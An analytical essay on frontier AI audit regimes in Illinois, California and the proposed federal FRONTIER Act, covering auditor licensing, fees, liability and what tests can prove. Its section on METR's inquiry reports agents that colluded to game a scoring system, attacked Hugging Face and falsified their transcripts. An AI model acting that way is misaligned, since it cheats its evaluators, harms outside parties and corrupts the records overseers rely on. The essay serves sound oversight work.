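Illinois requires large developers to undergo a compliance audit from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after they first count as large, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor examines whether the developer complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work. Internal controls are the procedures and people that make sure staff follow the rules. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements.

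The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version Governor Pritzker signed, gives the auditor all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may forbid copying and note-taking, or require the auditor to read the documents on company premises. The report must list the auditor's staff, methods and sources, so an outsider can at least tell how thorough the audit was.

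The Illinois audit covers more than the developer's own framework, because the same section of the bill also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer announces that its safeguards stop nearly all attempts at biological misuse, the auditor has a reason to ask for the evidence. The yearly audit under section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, covers only whether a large developer followed its framework, but the auditor gets access to staff and computer systems as well as documents.

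Under both texts, what an auditor can establish depends heavily on how the developer wrote its framework. The Illinois framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, the theft of model weights and internal use, but the developer chooses the thresholds. A specific promise, such as letting two outside teams attack the safeguards for four weeks before each release, is easy to check and therefore easy to fail, while a promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break. Lawyers who expect an audit have a reason to prefer the vague wording. The FRONTIER Act would limit this vagueness somewhat by letting the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks.

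*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, predicts deeper AI audits in which companies will have to back up their judgments about catastrophic risk and show that their safeguards work. An audit may go that far when a developer's framework promises a result. For example, if the developer promises safeguards that an expert can't defeat, the auditor has to find out whether an expert can defeat them. The minutes of a meeting may be enough evidence if the developer promises only to "consider" expert attacks.

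The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The penalty for missing the audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. An unfavorable report carries no penalty of its own, but it gives the attorney general a list of possible violations. Cooley warns that such reports could also become evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to review how legal privilege (the right to keep some communications with lawyers out of court) applies to an audit. If this leads staff to send their frankest criticism only to the company's lawyers, the auditor will have fewer candid documents to examine.

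### The adequacy assessment

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would require very large developers, and only them, to have a yearly compliance audit as well as continuing assessment by an IVO, the licensed auditor. The requirement would start a year after the Commerce Department first licenses an IVO that can take on a client, or 90 days after a developer first counts as very large, whichever is later.

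The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This includes risk from models that only the developer's staff use, so the review would cover an internal evaluation like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

The developer must give the IVO timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems on request. It may impose only narrow confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets and business information. The IVO must describe any important limit on its access in its report, and a developer that refuses access can face the bill's daily penalties. The IVO may hand parts of the work to specialists, but it stays responsible for the whole assessment.

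Suppose the IVO delivers a report on March 1 that finds a serious weakness.

1. **March 1.** The developer and the Commerce Department receive the report at the same time. It sets out the IVO's methods, the weakness and the corrections it recommends.
2. **By March 15.** The developer tells the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about those corrections.
3. **By March 22.** The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
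4. **By March 31.** The developer sends the department a post-assessment report, which includes its framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original assessment.
5. **By September 1.** The IVO delivers its next report. It can report more often if it thinks the risks call for it.

The department gets the report on the same day as the developer, so the developer can't hide a finding once the report is final. But the bill doesn't stop the auditor and the developer from discussing a draft beforehand. If officials think the developer has blacked out too much of the public copy, they can ask the department to review the redactions within 30 days.

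Six months is a long time in AI development, so the bill also provides for supplemental reports. Suppose the IVO decides on June 1 that a new ability has made its favorable finding out of date. It must tell the department and the developer by June 8. The developer then has until June 15 to reply to the IVO, which has seven days to give its opinion. The department must have both the reply and the opinion by June 29. If the IVO instead decides on June 1 that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, by June 4.

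The department can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to repeat the IVO's work after a serious incident or to check whether the developer made the corrections.

### Does the developer have to fix the problem?

As the bill stands, Section 5(g) requires a developer to describe its response to the recommended corrections, but probably doesn't require it to make them. A developer that replied that it would do nothing could argue that it had complied. The penalties cover refusing access, failing to reply and misleading the department, but don't clearly cover leaving the weakness in place.

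Two passages support the opposite reading. Section 5(b) refers to "corrective action obligations", which suggests that its drafters thought such obligations existed. The bill also requires the Commerce Department to write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But that requirement appears among the rules for auditors, and only auditors hold a license under the bill, so it may mean only that the department can make an IVO correct its own work. Anyone revising the bill should add a sentence to settle the question.

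After a refusal, the department would still have an unfavorable opinion from a licensed expert within a month, and the public would have at least a redacted account of the weakness. But the department can directly stop a model only if the model poses an *imminent* catastrophic risk. A model that the IVO considers unacceptable but not imminently dangerous could therefore fail repeated assessments and stay on the market.

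### When benefits outweigh a catastrophe

The IVO also needs to know what counts as acceptable. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The bill gives no formula. The most natural reading compares the benefits with the expected loss:

benefits > probability of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe

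Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but could contribute to a catastrophe costing $5 trillion, the value of 500,000 lives at $10 million each. The expected loss equals the benefits if the probability of the catastrophe is 0.4%. At 0.1%, the expected loss is $5 billion and the model passes, while at 1% it is $50 billion and the model fails.

This standard has an advantage over requiring zero risk, which would forbid every capable model. But it leads to some odd results.

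Under this standard, a more useful model can be more dangerous and still pass. If its benefits were $200 billion, it could pass with a probability of catastrophe just under 4%. The people who might die may not share in the benefits, and the standard doesn't require anyone to compensate them.

A developer could also pass without taking a cheap precaution. Suppose the probability is 0.3%, so the expected loss is $15 billion and the model passes. A $10 million safeguard would lower the probability to 0.1%, reducing the expected loss by $10 billion. Any sensible engineer would add it, and a court in a negligence case might well ask why the developer hadn't. The bill's standard doesn't require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk without it.

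The bill also doesn't specify a baseline for measuring benefits. If a rival's model can already do most of the same work, the new model might add only $1 billion in benefits. The break-even risk would then be 0.02%, and the model with a 0.1% risk would fail. The bill doesn't specify a period for the probability either, though a 0.1% risk per month is very different from a 0.1% risk over the model's whole life.

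The biggest difficulty is that nobody can measure the probability directly, so an IVO would have to calculate it by multiplying smaller guesses. Say there is a 10% chance that a capable group tries to use the model for an attack, a 20% chance that it gets past the safeguards, and a 5% chance that the attack then succeeds on a huge scale. The product is 0.1%, so the model passes. If each guess is too low by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is slightly over 1% and the model fails. Experts could easily be that wrong about any of the three, so two careful IVOs could look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

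### How much a clean test proves

Testing mostly helps to estimate whether an attacker can get past the safeguards, and even a perfect result proves less about that than most people expect.

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone sends it a dangerous request, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean result, a statistician usually sets this chance at 5%:

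(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would pass all 1,000 trials about one time in 20, and a model with a rate of 0.1% would pass them more than one time in three. If users sent 10 million such requests, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million clean trials.

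Real tests are weaker than this, because the formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what the model will face later. A thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Attackers search for an approach that works and then reuse it, rather than picking requests at random. Models may also behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them.

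Testing is better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If a tester gets usable instructions for a weapon out of a model, that is enough to show that the safeguards can fail, without any statistics. If a tester finds no dangerous ability, the model may be harmless, or the tester may not have been skilled enough to bring the ability out.

### From one model to the whole company

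An auditor can also assess a model correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways it can happen. Brundage leads the work at AVERI, an institute that promotes external audits of AI companies.

- The company runs dozens of models, and the auditor examines the best-behaved one. A riskier version may be in use inside the company, with more freedom to act than the public product.
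- The model stays the same but its surroundings change. The company connects it to a new tool or loosens a filter, and last month's findings no longer apply.
- Parts that are safe separately combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out in small steps as an agent.
- The company protects its public service well and its weights badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters that the auditor tested.

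To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take more skill to bring out; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
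| 2, moderate | Months | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

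At the first level of audit, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. At the second, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff and confirms that the model it is examining is the one customers use. At the third, the auditor can look at anything. The fourth is for readers who assume the company is actively cheating, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to checking compliance with an arms control treaty.

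They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote in January 2026, early audits at the first level had taken place, and they expected the second level to become practical by mid-2026. They described the third as very difficult at best and the fourth as infeasible for now.

The cost estimates are loose, as the paper acknowledges, and several of its authors work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI systems and might gain from more auditing. But the estimates would have to be far too low for money to be the main obstacle. A company just over the FRONTIER Act's threshold for "very large" spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a $5 million annual audit would add 0.15%. Skilled auditors and companies' willingness to open their files are probably scarcer than money.

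The laws don't use these levels, but they can be compared against them. The engrossed Illinois bill gives the auditor materials to read and controls to assess but no express right to test a model, so an auditor could satisfy it with work near the bottom of the scale. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would give the IVO continuing access to staff and systems, which is enough for the second level and parts of the third. But the IVO gets access "upon request", and it can't request records of a training run it doesn't know about. To find a large hidden run, it would need an account of how the company used all its chips, where the run would show up as missing computing time. The bill doesn't expressly require developers to keep such an account.

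Yearly audits can also be too infrequent. They may be enough for a company's governance, which changes slowly, but a new release or a serious incident calls for a fresh review. Brundage and colleagues think only automated monitoring can keep up with daily changes to a product. If an Illinois developer releases a substantially changed model every two months, its yearly auditor will be reviewing six versions, most of which customers no longer use.

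### METR's six days at OpenAI

An inquiry into the Hugging Face breach is the best recent example of what outsiders can learn inside a frontier developer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two people from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They investigated what the agents had done and why, which is different from a compliance audit or an adequacy assessment.

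OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking exercises, many of which contained mistakes that made them impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to cheat the automated scoring system. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. According to METR, their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

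The investigators needed OpenAI's records to work this out, including about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They could not have done it by testing a model from outside. They also needed more time than planned, since the first visit, which lasted two days, was meant to be the only one. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a much larger set.

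To check whether the new set was complete, the team then took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to an agent in the transcripts. They concluded that the set covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Any auditor who depends on a company's records should copy this method. But it relies on a sample, so even if the team had traced all 100 messages, up to about 3% of the activity could still have come from agents outside the set.

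The records were not entirely trustworthy. To fool the scoring system, some agents had learned to run one command while making the transcript show another. METR found such falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All of them looked like small tests, but the team could not rule out better-hidden ones. Like a financial auditor, an auditor of AI agents has to consider that managers may have altered the records, but also that the agents may have.

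The team could not read everything because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They handed much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. METR reports that the model made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' behavior too charitably, and that the team might not have noticed if the model had lied. Using another company's model would have removed one conflict of interest, but OpenAI might then have had to send its confidential data to a competitor.

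METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. That sum, which the headline of the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* describes as a cost in tokens, excludes the investigators' time and the hours OpenAI's staff spent answering questions. Computing alone came to more than $60,000 per day on site, so many independent researchers couldn't afford a similar inquiry unless the developer paid.

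OpenAI also controlled the limits of the inquiry. It set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with METR on seven questions. These left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. The investigators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the report notes it.

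METR admits that it depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. A reader who commented on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and control over what they publish, and suggested that Congress or a state might have to require both.

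That criticism seems fair, but the inquiry produced a detailed public account that was often unflattering to OpenAI. The inquiry didn't show whether OpenAI has fixed the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should also cover which training runs the agents learned this behavior from and whether the company's remedies would work. That could take weeks or months.

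### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

Auditors could get more time and access by working inside AI companies. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing people from outside organizations there as *embedded evaluators*. He committed Anthropic to the idea in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

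OpenAI has said that its agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator with access to the training logs at the time might have noticed this and asked about it, while an investigator who arrives in late July can only reconstruct what happened.

Evaluators who work inside a company for months make friends there and may come to see problems the way its staff do. The terms of their access matter more than where they work. Evaluators who can read everything but need the company's consent to publish, or to warn the government, protect the public much less than an independent verification organization (IVO) that must send its findings to the Commerce Department.

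The voluntary White House Accord of September 29, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is wider but looser. According to AP, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. A company could hire an auditor for a three-week test of one model or a year-long examination of all its work, and claim to have complied either way. Until the Illinois duty begins in January 2028, the companies can also change or end these arrangements at any time.

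## How auditors are licensed, paid and held liable

The companies that signed the White House Accord can choose any external auditor they like. In early December, six of them promised to hire one by the end of the month, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), published by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Outsiders will struggle to judge those choices because they can't see the evidence the auditor saw. A careless auditor can deliver a clean report, just as a careful one can, and can afford to charge less. Lawmakers who want to rely on audits therefore need a way to regulate the auditors.

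### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the main theory behind these schemes in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that officials know too little about AI to write good detailed rules, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. They would bring in licensed private regulators:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk.
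2. Private bodies apply for a license by showing that their methods can achieve that outcome.
3. Each company covered by the law must hire one of the licensed bodies and follow its requirements.
4. The bodies compete for clients, so they have a reason to find cheaper and better methods.
5. The government monitors the results and can revoke a body's license.

One objection is that companies will hire the most lenient body. Hadfield and Clark reply that the government can revoke a lenient body's license, which would end its business.

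This reply is convincing where failures are common. If the outcome were a limit on crashes by self-driving cars, officials could count the crashes under each regulator every year. Catastrophes are much rarer. Suppose each of a careful auditor's five clients has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and each of a lenient auditor's five clients has a 1% chance. The careful auditor has a 95% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, but the lenient one still has a 60% chance. Officials would learn little from a decade of results, so they would have to inspect the auditors' work instead.

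### California's register and its voluntary credential

California regulates auditors through two laws. Under one of them, AB 1405, nobody in California may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit from January 1, 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to an analysis on Mondaq. An audit is covered if it examines controls or processes that a company needs to comply with state law.

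To register under AB 1405, an auditor lists its certifications, its services and the laws it audits against, and supplies a written procedure that refers to recognized standards. It doesn't have to pass a test of skill. The rules on independence are stricter. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or take on an audit when a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to affect their judgment. They also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client company within the past 12 months. An engineer who left a developer's safety team in January 2029 could audit that team's work in February 2030. The agency can remove violators from the register and refer them to the attorney general.

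The definition of a covered audit would probably exclude METR's investigation at OpenAI, which reconstructed an incident and didn't check compliance with California law, so the register wouldn't cover it. The same may be true of an organization that only tests models for dangerous abilities.

SB 813 adds a voluntary credential, the IVO designation. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must show the agency its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it would use. The agency must consider the applicant's expertise, its handling of conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The procedures must take account of misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, security lapses and doubts about competence, but none of these makes removal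 automatic.

This is only part of a regulatory market. SB 813 doesn't set a level of risk that IVOs must secure, and no developer has to hire one. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis that described IVOs as "effectively super-auditors".

#### The dates, and the recommendations of November 2026

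SB 813 gave the agency until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs. On September 18, 2026, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved that deadline to **May 1, 2027**. This deadline is for publishing the criteria, so the first IVOs will come later. The deadline for the AB 1405 register is **December 1, 2027**. Summaries disagree about the register's deadline, and Mondaq's analysis gives both dates, perhaps because the order refers to the register only by a section number of the Government Code.

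The order also required the agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by November 16. The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, that day, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Governor Newsom announced it two days later. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the report, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

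The recommendations are much closer to her theory than SB 813 is. The state would set baseline standards and require independent assessment. IVOs would need a license, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or lacked technical skill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The IVOs would turn the state's standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings.

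The legislature would have to pass a law before any of this took effect. On November 23 Newsom said he had a draft ready and wanted it passed within 30 days, as Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators don't return to Sacramento until December 7, so they would have little more than two weeks. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

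### The federal license

Section 3(c) of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to write rules for licensing IVOs. A new under secretary for AI security would run the scheme.

An applicant would submit a plan that covers its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will recommend and check corrections, and who will do the work. The under secretary could grant a license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of risk. No auditor can ensure that, especially since the bill probably doesn't require developers to make the corrections an IVO recommends. Officials would therefore have to read the phrase loosely to license anyone.

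| | AB 1405 (California) | SB 813 (California) | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Anyone who sells audits of compliance with state law | Only auditors that want the IVO title | Anyone who acts as an IVO |
| What the applicant shows | Identity, credentials, procedures | Expertise, methods, independence from the client | An adequate plan, independence from the AI industry |
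| Must a developer hire one? | No | No | Yes, if it is "very large" |
| How an auditor loses it | The agency can remove violators | The agency can suspend or end the designation | The under secretary must revoke the license on any of six findings |
| Timing | Register due December 1, 2027; compulsory from January 1, 2029 | Criteria due May 1, 2027 | Rules due 180 days after enactment |

The biggest difference is how an auditor loses its status. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary *must* revoke the license of an IVO that misled officials in its plan, failed to follow the plan in a way that undermined its work, lost its independence, used methods that new technology has made obsolete, or broke its duties under section 5. An IVO also loses its license if models it verified fail to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, with one exception.

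Suppose an IVO approves a model, and officials later discover that the model gives serious help to people making biological weapons. They conclude that its risks outweigh its benefits. The IVO can keep its license only if it shows that it reported this weakness and recommended a correction good enough to solve the problem, and that the model failed because the developer didn't make that correction.

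This rule gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, but it doesn't allow for honest mistakes. Even a very good tester can miss a rare failure, and one miss could close the business. A sensible IVO would protect itself by reporting every weakness it could think of. A developer that receives 200 recommendations may not be able to tell which five matter. A better rule would let officials impose a smaller sanction for a mistake that a competent auditor could have made, and reserve revocation for careless or dishonest work.

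### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under both systems, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. SB 813 lets an IVO charge reasonable market rates but forbids it to accept a fee that depends on the result. Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for compliance auditors, and also bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other. Section 5 contains no such rule for IVOs. The Commerce Department could close the gap, since it would have to write conflict-of-interest rules and make IVOs report their funding sources. But it is strange that the bill itself is stricter about the compliance audit, since an IVO's judgment carries more weight.

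A ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove the pressure to please the client. Suppose an IVO charges $5 million a year and a satisfied client would keep it for ten years. A harsh report in the first year puts $45 million of future fees at risk, even though no payment depends on its findings. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, CalMatters reported. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, also sees a possible conflict of interest in evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

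The November report suggests that California consider having state officials assign auditors to developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit evaluators and fund their work. Under either arrangement, an auditor's next contract would depend less on giving the developer a favorable report, and experiments in other industries suggest that this dependence matters. But officials would need to know which auditor is competent for which job, and a developer would have to open its most valuable systems to people it hadn't picked. As a reasonable compromise, the state could draw an auditor at random from a short list of qualified ones, and the developer could object only on stated grounds, such as a security problem.

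The same report recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing project. This seems like a mistake because the surcharge would rise with the price of the audit. At a rate of 10%, a developer would pay an extra $500,000 for a thorough $5 million assessment, but only $50,000 for the cheapest acceptable assessment at $500,000. A charge based on the developer's revenue would raise money without making careful audits more expensive.

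### Too few auditors

Very few organizations can audit frontier AI. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyze models during training to help debug them.

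Strict independence rules would shrink this pool. Goodfire, for example, is helping OpenAI improve its models, so a rule against reviewing one's own work could disqualify it from auditing them. The federal test may exclude even more organizations, because an auditor that earned all its income from AI companies might be independent of each client, as California requires, but not of the industry. The bill leaves the details to the Commerce Department. If the department excluded everyone who had recently worked for an AI company, it would lose many of the people who know how to audit these models.

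Ties other than industry money also cause distrust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. Disclosing funding would let people see such ties, but it wouldn't settle which ones should disqualify an auditor.

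The FRONTIER Act handles a shortage of IVOs awkwardly. If the department never licensed an IVO with room for a client, the duty to hire one would never begin. But as soon as one licensed IVO had room for one client, every very large developer would have one year to hire an IVO. Those that couldn't find one in time could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

A shortage would also make it harder to revoke a license. Suppose five developers need an IVO, and three IVOs can each serve two of them. If the under secretary revokes one license, the remaining two IVOs can serve only four developers. Section 5 has no grace period for the developer left without an IVO. The under secretary would therefore be tempted to judge a weak IVO good enough to keep its license.

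Under Section 7, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates how federal programs work, would report to Congress each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others from entering the market, and how independent they are.

### Should states do this at all?

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies, has long argued that lawmakers shouldn't require outside AI audits before the profession has agreed on standards to audit against. It prefers that companies assess the impact of their own systems, and it wants national rules instead of separate rules in each state. Under a state scheme, an auditor working across the country could need a California registration, a California credential and a federal license. The paperwork would be a minor expense for a large accounting firm but a burden for a ten-person research group.

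Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, is the main advocate of IVOs. It argues that technology changes too fast for legislators to write the tests, so government should set the goals and leave expert bodies to work out how to verify that they are met. On this view, audits should not wait for mature standards, because auditors develop standards by doing audits.

Fathom seems to have the stronger argument for catastrophic risk. METR's team found important things at OpenAI without any official standard for such an inquiry. Without outside assessment, the public would depend on developers to report their own failures. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking for standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Many people in the field therefore agree with the BSA that standards are lacking but draw the opposite conclusion.

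The BSA's concern about duplication is harder to dismiss. SB 813 is meant to address it by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept audits a company has already had done for similar purposes. These provisions should help, but they don't spare an auditor from applying twice.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A weak report from an auditor with a state title might reassure customers and judges who don't know how little the auditor examined. SB 813 requires the agency to state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI model, but companies are unlikely to emphasize that in their marketing.

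### Who can sue the auditor

In ordinary tort law, someone who vouches for a product can owe a duty to the people who use it. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a woman who slipped in her new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had let the seller use its seal of approval. SB 813 gives IVOs no immunity, so an injured person could try a similar argument against one.

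The FRONTIER Act would remove that possibility for the largest harms. Under section 5(q), an IVO that had a license when it made its assessment would be immune from all federal and state claims for losses that result from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. The immunity doesn't extend to the model's developer, so injured people could still sue it.

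The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act, a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A plaintiff must show all three of these things:

- The defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose.
- It knew that it had no legal or factual justification.
- It disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

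The PREP Act specifies that this test is harder to meet than negligence or even recklessness. An IVO that took a bribe to hide a dangerous flaw would probably meet it, but one that skipped half its tests to save money and signed the report anyway might not, because a court could find that it was reckless but had no wrongful purpose.

The procedure makes such a case harder still. The plaintiff has to prove willful misconduct and causation by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". An IVO that followed its duties under section 5 and the department's rules and recommendations can't be guilty of willful misconduct. The case must go to a federal court, and the plaintiff can't demand documents until the IVO has had a chance to seek dismissal and the judge has ruled. The public gets only a redacted version of the assessment, and the government's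 copy is exempt from freedom of information requests. Without a whistleblower or an official investigation, a plaintiff might never find out what the IVO knew.

| What happens | What the IVO did | Can the victim sue the IVO? |
|---|---|---|
| An attack kills 200 people | Worked carelessly | No |
| An attack kills 200 people | Took a bribe to hide the flaw | Yes, with clear and convincing evidence |
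| An attack destroys $2 billion of a power company's equipment and injures nobody | Took a bribe to hide the flaw | No |
| An attack kills ten people | Worked carelessly | Perhaps, under state law |

The power company has no claim, even if the auditor was corrupt, because the exception doesn't cover property damage. The outcome for the ten deaths depends on how a court reads "catastrophic risk", because ten deaths fall short of the bill's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. On a literal reading, the immunity doesn't cover a smaller attack, so a careless IVO would be more exposed to liability after ten deaths than after 200. The IVO would argue that the same risk had materialized but killed fewer people than it might have.

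Section 5(q) also protects only licensed IVOs. A compliance auditor under section 4(c) gets no immunity. It is unclear whether specialists who do part of an IVO's work are immune, because the bill passes the IVO's obligations on to them but doesn't mention the IVO's immunity. A small biology lab might refuse to run tests on those terms.

#### The case for immunity

An auditor's fees are small compared with the damages it could face. If a court held an auditor responsible for 1% of a $10 billion disaster, it would owe $100 million, or 20 years of fees from a client that paid $5 million a year. Insurers have almost no history from which to price such a risk and might refuse to cover it. Well-funded firms with a lot to lose might then stay out of the market, leaving it to small companies that could go bankrupt rather than pay the damages. Fear of lawsuits could also make reports less useful,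 since lawyers would advise auditors to hedge their findings.

Giving IVOs immunity probably reduces victims' compensation very little. An IVO with $20 million in assets could pay at most 2% of a $1 billion loss, so the developer is the only defendant with close to enough money to cover it.

#### The case against it

Without lawsuits, holding IVOs accountable depends almost entirely on the Commerce Department. Section 5 forbids an IVO to knowingly mislead anyone in its reports, but the section's civil penalties apply only to developers. The general federal law against false statements to the government could still apply to a deliberate lie. For careless work, the main sanction is losing the license. If officials are overworked, or under political pressure to leave a company alone, a careless IVO may face no sanction.

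Whether lawsuits would make auditors more careful depends on how much an auditor has to lose. Suppose careful work costs an IVO an extra $1 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a catastrophe blamed on it from 1% to 0.1%. The IVO has $20 million in assets and a license worth another $30 million in future profits.

- **Lawsuits:** careful work saves it 0.9% × $20 million = $180,000 a year in expected losses.
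- **Losing the license after a catastrophe:** careful work saves it 0.9% × $30 million = $270,000 a year.

Together these come to $450,000, which is less than careful work costs. An IVO that cared only about money would therefore do careless work with or without immunity. But the bill also lets the department order a repeat of any assessment. If it had one in ten repeated and always caught careless work, carelessness would cost the IVO an expected 10% × $30 million = $3 million a year. Frequent repeat assessments would therefore do much more than lawsuits to keep this IVO careful, provided that Congress funded them and officials were willing to revoke licenses.

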